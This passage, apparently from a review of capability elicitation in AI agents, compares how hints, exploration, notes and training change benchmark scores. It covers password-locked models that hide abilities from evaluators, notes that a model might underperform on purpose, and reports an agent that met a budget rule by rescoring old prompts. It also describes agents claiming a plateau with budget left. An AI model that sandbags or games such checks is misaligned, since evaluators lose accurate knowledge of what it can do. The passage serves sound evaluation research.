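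The run on practice data for reinforcement learning is a clear execution failure. The missing method trains a generator to produce synthetic experience for the learner, and the agent's plan described this correctly. However, the agent's generator never produced anything, and the store of synthetic data was empty at every check. The agent predicted that results would improve as its jobs continued. Its final score was 71, compared with 4,101 for the paper's method and 3,395 for the best older method.

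In another hinted run, Claude Code launched a training job that crashed. Over the next eight hours, the agent checked the log file at least six times and noticed that it had stopped changing. It concluded that the computer was probably slow to write the output and kept waiting.

Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that carrying out ideas limits agents more than coming up with them. Their scoring makes that result likely. On four of the five tasks, the best older method already scores at least 0.95, and its code is in the agent's starting folder. An agent that just ran that method correctly would score far above the unhinted average of 0.39, so not knowing the new idea can explain only a small part of the shortfall on those tasks. It could still explain why agents so rarely beat the older methods. On the first task in the table, more than 20 runs all produced variations on the same approach.

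### When the solution lowers the score

In *InnovatorBench*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 even more help by putting a description of the reference solution directly after the task description. They say an experienced researcher who followed this hint could get about 80% of the score. The benchmark has 20 tasks on language-model research, scored so that a simple baseline gets close to 0 and the reference solution close to 80.

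The agent's average score fell from 24.0 to 13.9. It rose in two of the six research areas and fell in the other four.

| Area | Average without the hint | Average with the hint | Tasks where the score rose | Tasks where it fell | Tasks at zero both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting training data | 25.5 | 15.2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Filtering data | 30.9 | 16.9 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Augmenting data | 22.7 | 1.0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
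| Designing a loss function | 13.0 | 22.7 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Designing a reward | 11.6 | 15.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Building a scaffold | 36.6 | 21.0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

(A loss function is the quantity that training tries to make small.)

Wu and colleagues think hints helped on the loss-function and reward tasks because these require the most exploration, which the hints let the agent skip. They argue that on the data tasks, the agent with a hint tried to reproduce the reference solution exactly and made small errors in its training and inference scripts. Without the hint, it had used simpler methods of its own that worked better.

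The evidence that hints do harm is weaker than the averages suggest. Scores fell on nine tasks and rose on six, which could easily happen by chance if hints made no difference. Two tasks produced about two thirds of the total drop. The agent's score fell from 81 to 29 when it had to select 800 good mathematics problems from 10,000, and from 86 to 5 when it had to create training data about people's changing mental states. On both tasks the agent had matched or beaten the reference solution without help, so it had little to gain from the hint. On the second task, the run lasted 40 minutes with the hint and five and a half hours without it. An agent that sees a ready-made solution may stop looking for improvements sooner, though a single short run isn't enough to show that this happened.

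Even with a detailed solution, the agent scored far below the reference score on most tasks. On five of them it scored zero with and without the hint, and not knowing the method can't explain the zeros, at least in the hinted runs.

### Where hints help and where they don't

A small extension of the earlier formula accounts for most of this pattern. Besides *d*, the chance of finding and trying a route unaided, and *e*, the chance of success on it, it needs *f*, the agent's chance of success when it does something else. If a hint always puts the agent on the route and changes nothing else, the success rate goes from *d* × *e* + (1 − *d*) × *f* to *e*. The gain is

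(1 − *d*) × (*e* − *f*)

The same holds if *e* and *f* are average scores instead of probabilities. A hint helps a lot when the agent rarely takes the route unaided and would do much better with it than with its usual approach. If its usual approach works better, the hint lowers the score.

For Sol in Memphis, *f* was at most about one lamp and *e* was about nine. In SciCrafter, an agent that doesn't know that signals fade has little chance of wiring a large circuit, so *f* is also low. In the practice-data task from *ResearchGym*, *e* was close to zero, so even a correct idea could not help. On the two *InnovatorBench* tasks with the largest drops, *f* was at least as high as the reference solution's score.

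The value of *e* seems to depend on how much work remains after the hint and how quickly the agent can notice mistakes. In Minecraft and Memphis, agents mostly lacked facts, such as how a signal fades or who can wire a lamp. Once they had these facts, they could use them in short steps, and they could usually see when a step failed because a lamp stayed dark or a worker reported a problem. In the research tasks, agents still had hours of programming and training to do once they had the idea, and a crashed job could look much like a slow one.

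One of the *InnovatorBench* tasks where a hint helped fits this explanation. The agent had to modify GRPO, the training method described earlier, to keep the model's answers from becoming too uniform. It had to change only part of one file, and Wu and colleagues supplied the training script. Most of the difficulty was therefore in knowing the method, and the hint raised the score from 4.5 to 29.4.

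Differences between the models may also contribute. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are from 2025, and current models may be much better at carrying out a research idea. If so, the same hints would now remove more failures. But age can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-72B is older than both and still doubled its success rate in SciCrafter with hints.

An agent may have the skill even if a hint leaves its score unchanged, because the gain in the formula is zero whenever *e* equals *f*, including when both are high. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 did nearly as well when it left most of the relevant skill files closed, so telling it which files to open would probably have changed its score very little, however well it could use them.

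## Does exploring first, without a task or reward, bring out more ability?

The hints described so far came from people who already knew what the agent was missing. An agent that can explore an environment before it has a task may be able to write its own hints.

In reward-free exploration, the agent receives an interaction budget, say 100 steps, and an instruction to learn what it can about the environment. When it stops or the budget runs out, it writes a summary. It then receives a task in the same environment and works on it with the summary in its context.

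For the agent in the shop, a summary that mentions `merge` would raise *d*, the chance of finding and trying the route. A warning against matching customers by town would raise *e*, the chance of succeeding once the agent tries it. A better score after exploring can therefore come from fewer discovery failures, fewer execution failures, or both.

### Measuring how much an agent has explored

*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested the method in three text environments: ALFWorld, which has household tasks; ScienceWorld, which simulates science experiments; and TextCraft, where the agent gathers materials and combines them using recipes it has to discover.

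To measure exploration separately from success, they use *checkpoint coverage*. A program reads the simulator's internal state and lists the places, objects and valid actions that a competent explorer should find. Coverage is the fraction of this list that the agent reaches:

coverage = checkpoints reached / checkpoints on the list

The program matches text to decide which checkpoints the agent has reached. A place counts when its description appears, an object when it appears after the agent interacts with or examines something, and an action when the agent carries it out successfully. An agent that reaches 14 of 40 checkpoints has 35% coverage. Coverage measures what the agent encountered rather than what it wrote down, and it requires a simulator whose internal state the evaluator can read.

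Several models then explored for up to 100 steps, and the same small model, Qwen3-4B, attempted the tasks with each explorer's summary. Without a summary, Qwen3-4B succeeded on 23.4% of tasks. The figures below are averages over the three environments.

| Explorer | Steps used | Coverage | Change in Qwen3-4B's success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 9 | 12.6% | −1.2 |
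| Qwen3-4B | 43 | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 31 | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 62 | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

On ScienceWorld, Claude reached 89% of the checkpoints and LLaMA reached 34%, though both took about 98 steps, so persistence alone doesn't explain Claude's advantage.

The evidence that poor notes do harm is weaker than the evidence that good notes help. Notes from the five open-weight explorers lowered success in all three environments, but mostly by a point or two. Ye and colleagues compared all the explorers in each environment with the same run without notes, so if that run happened to score high, all five would look harmful there. The three changes for Qwen2.5-7B are also identical to those the paper reports when Qwen2.5-7B does the tasks itself, so the executor in that row may not have been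 Qwen3-4B.

Even with Claude's notes, Qwen3-4B failed 68% of the tasks. Claude had seen nearly everything on the checkpoint lists, so most of the remaining failures probably come from how Qwen3-4B used the information, or from what the summaries left out.

### Training an agent to explore

Training that rewards only completed tasks made both Qwen models explore less. One agent trained this way read the opening description of a bedroom and immediately declared itself done. Telling an agent to explore also helps only a little. Engländer and colleagues found that such an instruction only slightly increased the use of planted solutions.

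Ye and colleagues therefore rewarded exploration directly. They trained models with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, scoring exploration runs by checkpoint coverage and task runs by success. Their main version has five task runs for each exploration run. The success rates below are for Qwen3-4B, which now did both the exploring and the tasks.

| Training | Straight to the task | After exploring first |
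|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploring first helped only the models trained to explore, and only by two or three points. The training itself had a much larger effect. It raised one model's score from 23.4% to 48.7% without any exploration phase, even though that model had never been rewarded for completing a task. The model had presumably learned how these environments work, such as which commands they accept, and it could use this on the test tasks because they came from the same three environments.

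Exploration training also changed how agents responded to errors. In failed runs, agents with only task training repeated actions 63.4% of the time and never recovered from an error. With exploration training, the repetition rate was 24.9% and the recovery rate was 20.1%. One agent without exploration training, which had to cool a mug, spent its last five steps repeating a command that could not work because the agent was not at the fridge. An agent with both exploration training and good notes finished the same task in seven steps.

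Even after training, exploring first does not always help. With a budget of only ten steps, the notes lowered success whichever model wrote them. Ye and colleagues also tried six mixtures of task and exploration runs on ALFWorld. In the mixture with five exploration runs for each task run, exploring first reduced success from 79.5% to 73.2%, a drop they do not explain.

### Rewarding notes for being useful

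An agent can cover a great deal of an environment and still write useless notes. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents for Spontaneous, Reward-Free Self-Evolution via World Knowledge Exploration*, a study from Tencent, rewarded the notes for their effect on later tasks:

reward = success rate with the notes − success rate without them

They calculate this reward only during training, from 600 questions about 20 websites. At test time, the agent explores an unfamiliar site with no questions or score and writes a document about it.

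Gemini 2.5 Pro explored each training site and wrote three sets of notes. Zhang, Ma and colleagues kept the set that most improved the answers of an untrained model, Qwen3-30B. The models in training first learned to imitate the runs, averaging 375 steps each, that produced the kept notes. They then explored the sites themselves and trained for two more rounds on their own most useful runs.

The tests used questions from two benchmarks, WebWalker and WebVoyager, excluding those the models could answer from memory. The table gives the percentage answered correctly.

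| Source of the notes | Qwen3-30B, WebWalker | Qwen3-30B, WebVoyager | Seed-36B, WebWalker | Seed-36B, WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 22.0 | 41.1 | 16.3 | 39.9 |
| The model itself, untrained | 19.5 | 40.8 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.9 | 55.9 | 31.3 | 56.8 |
| The model itself, trained | 40.9 | 57.4 | 37.5 | 56.8 |

The untrained models had the same instructions as Gemini and could take up to 500 steps, but their notes made little difference or did some harm. Zhang, Ma and colleagues attribute this to noise and invented details in the notes. Giving a model time to explore evidently doesn't help if it explores badly. An evaluator who tried the method only on untrained Qwen3-30B could have concluded that the model lacked the ability to answer these questions, even though it could answer more of them with Gemini's notes.

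Notes can also contain part of an answer. One question asked for the number of days between two dates on a conference website. Without notes, Qwen3-30B found one date, guessed the other from "historical patterns" and gave the wrong answer. With notes that already contained one date, it quickly found the other. In the earlier classification of hints, these notes are more than pointers to where to look, because they include half of the solution.

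### When untrained models explore usefully

Untrained models have done better when a program directed their exploration. In *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent ten users for each website, such as a newcomer who wants to see what happens if they search for a flight without choosing a date. An agent explored the site for each user, taking up to 30 steps. After every action, a model wrote a one-sentence rule about its effect, and OpenAI's o3 later removed trivial or repeated rules.

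On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on websites built to resemble real ones, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 12% to 18% with rules that GPT-4.1 had collected, and to 19% with rules it wrote from its own exploration. A weak, untrained explorer was good enough here, perhaps because the invented users gave it things to try and the filter removed much of the noise. In a separate test of function calling, the filter accounted for 3 of the 8.5 points that GPT-4.1 gained.

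The results for GPT-4.1 on WebArena are less clear. Chen and colleagues report that overall success rose from 30% to 35%. Success rose from 2% to 23% on tasks that involve several sites, but there are only 48 of these, and success fell by three or four percentage points on the three sites with the most tasks. Weighting the reported rates by the number of tasks gives a rise from 33.8% to 34.6%, or about seven more tasks out of 812. Chen and colleagues suggest that on sites that work as expected, the rules add little information and the longer context hinders the agent.

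### Latent ability or a new skill?

Qwen3-30B's rise from 22.0% to 40.9% involves at least two abilities, exploring a site well enough to write good notes and using those notes to answer questions.

The second was at least partly a latent capability. Gemini's notes raised the untrained Qwen3-30B's score by 8 points on WebWalker and 15 on WebVoyager, and notes from the trained Seed-36B raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter model's score by 18 points on two kinds of website. These models could already use such information but had not been finding it.

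Exploration looks more like a new skill than one the model already had, although "spontaneous" in the paper's title might suggest otherwise. The untrained model had plenty of time and detailed instructions but still wrote notes that didn't help. It improved after learning from hundreds of steps of a stronger model's behaviour on each site. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a better procedure, like the one with invented users, might have drawn useful exploration from the same untrained model.

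The experiment also lacks a comparison that would help separate the two abilities. In the last row of the table, the trained model both writes the notes and answers the questions, but the table doesn't include its score without notes. Training on hundreds of steps of web browsing may have made it better at browsing. The gains for other models show that the notes themselves help, but some of the 19 points could come from better execution.

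*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) points out that an evaluator can mistake a language model's general knowledge for something it learned by interacting with an environment. The task-trained agent that stopped in the bedroom after one step still wrote a confident summary of how such environments work, nearly all of it from prior knowledge. A useful control would be to have the model write notes about an environment it has not visited. If those notes helped as much as notes from a real visit, the exploration would have contributed nothing.

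Amayuelas and colleagues would reserve the word "curious" for systems that predict how the environment will respond, choose actions that should improve those predictions, and keep the improvement. By that standard, exploring an environment and writing a summary of it is not enough to show that an agent is curious.

### Practising with feedback

*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this kind of deliberate experiment, though its agent has a task while it practises. The agent is tested on physics puzzles in which it places a red ball and a simulator computes the result. In the catapult puzzle, the ball has to fall on one end of an arm and fling a green ball to a target. The agent can inspect the scene and simulate a placement before committing to it, within 25 turns.

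The HExA method does not change the model's weights. The agent works through a batch of practice puzzles. A second model reads the records, compares successes with failures, and writes general rules and common mistakes into a file called a skill bank. The best entries are included in the agent's context for the next batch. After practice, the file stays unchanged while the agent works on new layouts.

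One rule in the catapult file is to try the midpoint, instead of continuing in small steps, when a small change in the drop moves the landing point a long way. On one new layout, the target was at 3.50. The agent's first trial landed at 4.78 and its second, from a greater height, at −0.92. It then followed the rule and tried the height halfway between the two, which landed at 3.29, close enough to solve the puzzle.

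Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11% of new catapult layouts when it could experiment but kept nothing from earlier puzzles, and 83% with the skill bank. On another hard puzzle, its success rate rose from 20% to 96%. GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 6% to 100% on one of these puzzles and from 0% to 76% on the other, measured against a baseline without experiments or a skill bank.

The content of the file matters. On a third puzzle, Sonnet solved 50% of layouts with the right skills, 12% with an empty file and 9% with skills of similar length from a different puzzle. But the file was not enough by itself. On the two hard puzzles, Sonnet solved an average of 19% of layouts with the file but no chance to experiment, or 45% with extended reasoning. When it could also try placements and learn only whether each one worked, it solved 90%.

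This is practice with feedback rather than reward-free exploration. The second model sees a score for each run, based on success and speed. Hiding those scores lowered the success rate on every puzzle where Chandra and colleagues tried it. But the weights never change, so the results show how much the same model can do with better information about one kind of puzzle.

### Letting a smaller network explore

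A separate, smaller network can explore on behalf of an agent's language model. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called SCOUT, in which networks of about 10,000 parameters learn games such as Sudoku and a small Rubik's Cube by trial and error. A program turns their best games into text, which the language model learns to imitate. The language model then plays the games itself and trains by reinforcement learning.

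This method raised Qwen2.5-3B's average score across the games from 0.18 to 0.86, out of a maximum of 1. Reinforcement learning alone raised it to only 0.38. The results on 4-by-4 Sudoku help explain the difference.

| Model | Untrained | Reinforcement learning only | Imitation only | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
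| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.98 |

The 7B model already solved some puzzles before training, and reinforcement learning alone worked fairly well for it. The three smaller models solved none before training and gained little from reinforcement learning until imitating the small networks gave them the missing training signal.

Wang and colleagues write that the last stage "activates" a latent capability, citing the 3B model's rise from 0.29 to 0.97. They mean an ability that the model had learned by imitation but did not yet show. The rise doesn't show that the original model, which scored zero, could already play Sudoku. SCOUT is also not reward-free, because the small networks had trained on the games' own rewards.

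The quality of the explorer mattered more in some games than in others. When Wang and colleagues stopped training the small networks after a tenth of the usual time, the 3B model that imitated them still reached 0.98 on Sudoku. On the hardest version of the Rubik's Cube, it reached only 0.60, compared with 0.90 after imitating fully trained networks.

### Early experience

An agent can also learn from exploration by changing its weights instead of writing notes. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta and Ohio State University, starts with records of experts completing tasks. At each step in a record, the model proposes alternative actions, and a program carries them out and saves the results. If the expert entered a valid date on a booking site, the model might try an invalid one and get an error message.

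They use these results in two ways. In the first, the model learns to predict what each action leads to, and then to imitate the expert. In the second, it sees the results of its own action and the expert's, writes an explanation of why the expert's was better, and trains on the explanation and the expert's action. Neither method uses a reward, but the model still learns from the expert records which actions are good.

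Both methods beat plain imitation for all three models on all eight benchmarks, by 0.6 to 18.4 points. Explanations raised Llama 3.1 8B's success rate at planning trips from 17.2% to 32.2%, and prediction raised its success rate on a simulated shopping site from 47.3% to 58.6%. Models trained this way also stayed ahead after further reinforcement learning.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues included a control that the work on notes lacks. They had the model write explanations of the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to. Training on these explanations lowered the shopping score from 47.3% to 25.0%. Evidently the results of real actions were important, and more text about the task could not replace them.

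Later work has tried to get some of this benefit without extra exploration. Models that imitate expert records are usually trained only on the actions. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) also trained the model to predict the computer's responses in the same records. This made little difference at first, but after reinforcement learning the 8-billion-parameter model solved 27.0% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 23.6% for the usual method. On a single attempt it did slightly worse, at 11.0% against 12.3%. It seems to have kept using a wider range of commands, which helps when an agent has many attempts. Training on responses first and actions afterwards did not have this benefit.

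Other successors reintroduce reward. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) adds prediction to reinforcement learning on tasks, and *Model What Matters* (2026) restricts prediction to the parts of a response that are relevant to later decisions. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) values a predicted change by its effect on task success.

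### Did the comparison get the same budget?

An agent that explores first takes more steps and reads more text than one that starts the task immediately. This difference is acceptable when testing what the agent could do with ample resources. But showing that exploring first is a good use of those resources requires a comparison with an agent that starts immediately and has the same total resources. Most of these studies don't include that comparison.

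| Study | What comes before the test task | Extra budget for the comparison run |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Up to 100 steps in the environment | None |
| Zhang, Ma and colleagues | Up to 500 steps on each website | None |
| Chen and colleagues | About 7 million tokens for each website | None |
| Chandra and colleagues | Practice on other layouts of the puzzle | Same practice for the methods that store past runs |
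| Wang and colleagues | Training of small networks, then imitation | More GPU time than SCOUT |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Trying alternatives to the expert's actions | Same number of training steps, but no extra interaction |

The simplest way to use an extra budget is to try the task again. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B succeeded 30.9% of the time alone and 37.2% with Claude's notes. If every task were equally hard, at least one of two independent attempts would succeed 52% of the time. If the model always solved some tasks and never solved the others, a second attempt would leave the success rate at 30.9%. The true figure lies between these two, so a second attempt might do better or worse than Claude's notes. The agent would also need a way to tell which attempt had worked.

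For websites, exploration adds fewer steps per question when more questions share the notes. The Tencent tests have about 32 questions per site, so 500 steps of exploration add at most 16 steps per question. Notes saved about 4 steps per question on WebWalker, so a site would need around 120 questions before the notes saved as many steps as a full 500-step exploration used. Exploration also led to many more correct answers. The step count leaves out the help the agent got from a program that had already sorted each site's pages into groups and scored their importance.

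Raising the step limit would not by itself make this comparison fair, because Qwen3-30B without notes stopped after an average of 24 of the 100 steps it was allowed. An evaluator would have to make the model continue, for example by asking for several attempts and letting it keep a record of each.

The 7 million tokens that Chen and colleagues used on each site average 37,000 to 66,000 per task on WebArena, because each site has over a hundred tasks. Someone with only one task on an unfamiliar site would use all 7 million for it.

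SCOUT outperformed reinforcement learning alone and, at least on the hardest Rubik's Cube task, used fewer GPU-hours (9.6 compared with 24). This count excludes the small networks' exploration, which took about ten minutes on an ordinary processor. Excluding it is reasonable for a game that a computer can simulate with little compute, but not for an environment where each action takes time or money.

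Chandra and colleagues make the closest comparisons. HExA, which distils rules from practice puzzles, solved 83% of catapult layouts, compared with 11% without memory. Methods that instead stored past runs from the same practice puzzles solved 63% and 49%, so much of the gain came from having practised at all. Chandra and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-3B the same amount of interaction as either HExA practice or GRPO training. HExA scored 23.3% against GRPO's 20% on one easier puzzle, and 12% against 6% on another. GRPO needed 3.2 times as much interaction to catch up on the first puzzle and 1.5 times as much on the second.

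## If a hint unlocks success, was the skill there already?

If an agent fails a task alone but succeeds with a hint, it may have had the skill already and lacked only information. Whether we can conclude this depends on what the hint contained. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a model has a capability if it shows it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For example, when testing whether a model can translate French words, it is reasonable to ask it to imitate a professional translator, but not to paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt.

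The same hint can supply one ability and reveal another. A model that translates with the dictionary's help has shown that it can look words up, an ability the dictionary did not supply, but not that it knows French. In the shop, an agent that gives the right count after someone pastes in the help page can evidently apply a command from its documentation, though it may not have known the command beforehand and might never have opened the page itself.

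Failure after a hint can also mislead, because the agent may misread the hint or follow it too literally. Ibrahim, Rozanov and Rei (2025), in *Fine-Tuning with RAG for Improving LLM Learning of New Skills*, gave hints to two Qwen2.5 models on the household tasks of ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent must buy a product matching a description. GPT-4o had written the hints from the agents' failed runs on other tasks. They were short pieces of advice, such as including the size, colour and price in a search, and each agent received three at the start of a task.

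On ALFWorld, the hints raised the 7B model's success rate from 26% to 71%. On WebShop, they lowered its average score from 28 to 18 out of 100 but raised the 14B model's from 61 to 67. Ibrahim and colleagues think the hints pushed the 7B model towards the wrong product attributes or made its searches too narrow. The 7B model could do better than 18, since it scored 54 after training on its own successful runs, with no hints at any stage.

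### Isn't finding the route the skill?

One could object that it is too lenient to call a failure a "discovery failure" because the agent succeeds with a hint. A student who completes a proof after the teacher supplies the key step has not shown that they can prove theorems. In research, choosing the approach is often most of the work. On this view, an agent that needs to be told about `merge` is worse at the job than one that doesn't.

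The objection is right that finding a route is a skill, but which score to use depends on what the score is for. If the shopkeeper will leave the agent alone with the database, the unhinted score is the better forecast of how the agent will do. The hinted score is better if the shopkeeper can put three lines about `merge` in the agent's standing instructions.

Discovery failures also tend to be shorter-lived than execution failures, because they can disappear quickly once someone publishes the method or improves the scaffold, while execution failures often last until there is a better model. The hinted score may therefore be a better guide to what agents will be doing in six months, even if no agent today would find the route alone.

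### Controls on what the hint contains

A score can rise after a hint for several reasons, and an evaluator can test for most of them with a few extra runs. Suppose the agent in the shop answers 412 without a hint and 371, the right answer, with the hint "use `merge`, which combines records of the same customer".

| Control | Example in the shop | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Say only that a route exists | "The database has a command that solves this problem." | The agent only needed to know that searching was worthwhile. |
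| Give an irrelevant hint of equal length | A line about how to print receipts | Any extra text would have changed the agent's behaviour. |
| Give a wrong hint | "Use `find`, which removes duplicate records." | Any confident instruction would have helped. |
| Set a new task of the same kind | Count suppliers whose names have several spellings | The hint contained the answer to this one task. |
| Remove the hint afterwards | Ask about April without the hint | The agent depends on having the hint in front of it. |

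Testing an irrelevant hint is easy and often informative. In the physics puzzles described earlier, for example, notes about a different puzzle helped no more than an empty file did.

A wrong hint also helps to interpret failures. If the agent follows a wrong hint to try `find` and fails, it evidently acts on hints, so if it also fails after the correct hint, it more likely executed the hint badly than ignored it. The wrong hint has to be plausible, or the agent may rightly dismiss it.

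Retesting the agent without the hint is informative only if the agent keeps notes or a memory of the hinted run, or has trained on such runs. If the evaluator clears the context and the model's weights have not changed, the score should return to its old level whether the hint revealed an ability or supplied one.

Another check is to give the same hint to a much weaker agent. If the weaker agent also succeeds, the hint probably supplied most of the solution. In the path puzzles, stating the rules raised Claude Opus 5's score to nearly perfect but hardly helped Qwen3.8-27B, so the rules did not contain the solutions.

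### Telling an agent that a better answer exists

In one optimization task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model produce poems a hidden judge would score highly. It could spend a fixed budget on the judge's scores for sample poems. On its own, it used a smaller share of the budget when the budget was larger.

Experimenters then told the agent that the judge's taste was learnable, that some prompt would score around 9, and that a prompt scoring around 4 was far from the best. They also advised it to keep looking for different kinds of hypotheses. None of this revealed what the judge liked, but the agent got better results without requesting more scores. Telling GPT-5.5 only that the task was learnable tripled its result, from 0.133 to 0.412 on a normalized scale.

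They also changed the scaffold. Whenever the agent submitted its prompt, the program stopped the agent and started a fresh copy in the same workspace. The new copy received the current prompt, a summary from its predecessor and the files of earlier scores. This handoff and the added advice together roughly doubled the final result at every budget.

Cruder ways of making the agent persist worked badly. When the program responded to each submission with a message to work harder, the agent claimed in 13 of 15 runs that it had reached a plateau or run out of ideas, with more than half of the budget left on average. When the agent had to use 95% of the budget before finishing, it used up the remainder by rescoring old prompts in large batches.

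The agent worked out the judge's preferences itself, so this is much better evidence of latent capability than success after seeing a worked solution. But better use of the same effort doesn't explain all of the doubling. With a budget of 1,000 scores, agents that the program restarted in this way produced about 2.4 times as much text as those that received only the advice. An agent that knows a score of 9 is possible also knows when not to stop. A user with a new problem couldn't honestly give the agent that information, because they wouldn't know whether a near-perfect solution exists.

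### Models with a planted ability

In most of these experiments, nobody knows for certain what the model could do before the hint. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They fine-tuned a capable model (trained it further on chosen examples) to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, and they knew how much there was to recover because the password still worked.

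In programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. Locked models trained on poorer demonstrations from another model, Llama 7B, did better than Llama but often stayed well below their own hidden performance.

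Without good demonstrations, the results of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers depended on how well the locked model performed at the start. Training recovered most of the ability to write and criticize code. It worked much less well on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, a weak model whose solutions were almost never correct and so almost never earned a reward. This is the missing training signal described earlier, in a model that was known to have the skill.

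The demonstrations also illustrate a useful way to tell revealing from teaching, which is to compare how much information went in with how much performance came out. One worked example can't teach a model to program. The set-up contains a rough check on this, because Pythia-1B had itself trained on the capable model's answers to a tenth of the programming problems, about 380 of them, and was still weak. (Pythia is a smaller model, so it may also have learned less from each example.)

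In one sanity check, training the locked models on the *weak* model's answers slightly raised their scores on two of the four tasks. This resembles a wrong hint that helps, and it means that even an improvement after training doesn't necessarily come from what the examples taught.

Tests on locked models show how often a method misses an ability the model has. Measuring how often the method appears to find an ability the model lacks would require running it on a model known to lack that ability. The lock is also artificial. An agent that fails to use `merge` because it never opens a help page isn't blocked by a password, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that abilities hidden in other ways may be harder to bring out. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

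Researchers have since built stronger locks with circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing. On multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction, prompting still recovered the hidden knowledge, but directly altering the model's internal activity did not. On programming tasks, only further training recovered the ability. An evaluator who tried only prompts on such a model would have wrongly concluded that it could not program, when it could if given the password. A model might also hold back on purpose, in which case its failures would be weak evidence about its abilities, with or without hints.

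### Training with hints and then taking them away

After an agent trains on runs in which it had a hint, an evaluator can test how well it performs without one. Ibrahim and colleagues did this with their shopping and household agents. They collected the successful hinted runs from 1,200 training tasks in each environment, deleted the hints from the records, and trained the same model on the edited records. For comparison, they trained another copy on the successful runs of the agent that never had hints. They then tested both copies on new tasks.

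| | ALFWorld success, 7B | WebShop score, 7B | ALFWorld success, 14B | WebShop score, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, no hints | 26.5% | 28.1 | 79.9% | 60.9 |
| Hints during the test | 71.3% | 18.5 | 82.1% | 67.1 |
| Trained on unhinted successes | 62.7% | 54.4 | 85.5% | 72.1 |
| Trained on hinted successes, hints removed | 73.9% | 61.0 | 91.0% | 72.4 |

The models trained on hinted runs did at least as well without hints as the untrained models did with them. The third row shows that most of this improvement did not depend on the hints. For the 7B model, training on its own unhinted successes produced about three quarters of the gain on ALFWorld and four fifths of the gain on WebShop. On WebShop, the hints made almost no difference to the 14B model's final score.

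Part of the remaining gain may come from having more training data. The 7B model succeeded far more often on ALFWorld with hints, so it probably had more than twice as many successful runs to learn from. Ibrahim and colleagues did not equalize the number of runs, and they trained each model only once.

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) uses hints where an agent has almost no successes to learn from. The researchers chose mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. For each one, they took a human solution and found the shortest opening section that let the model finish correctly at least once. They then ran reinforcement learning on an equal mix of the original problems and the same problems with this opening attached. The model was never trained to copy the human text and was rewarded only for how it continued.

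The table gives results without guidance, in per cent. The model trained on the hard problems, while those from HMMT, a student mathematics tournament, were new to it.

| Training | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | HMMT, one attempt | HMMT, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 29.1 | 53.0 |
| Imitating the full human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 24.5 | 48.1 |
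| Reinforcement learning without guidance | 13.6 | 32.9 | 31.0 | 63.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with guidance (POPE) | 15.5 | 42.5 | 37.8 | 67.5 |

Guidance during training therefore improved later performance without guidance, including on new problems. Qu and colleagues explain this as stitching. With the opening supplied, the model learns how to finish from a promising position, so later it only needs to reach a similar position by itself. Because the model often goes back over earlier steps while reasoning, the guided runs also give it practice near the start of the problem.

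They tested this explanation by telling the model not to restate or refer to any part of the opening. The model then did better on guided problems and worse on unguided ones. Practice with a hint can thus make an agent better at using the hint without making it equally good at solving problems without one. An evaluator who looked only at scores on guided problems would have chosen the version that did worse on unguided ones.

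Training the model to imitate the human solutions lowered its tournament scores, even though those solutions contain all the mathematics it needed. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between how people write solutions and how the model reasons. Evidently, a model can be trained on the right content without learning the skill.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

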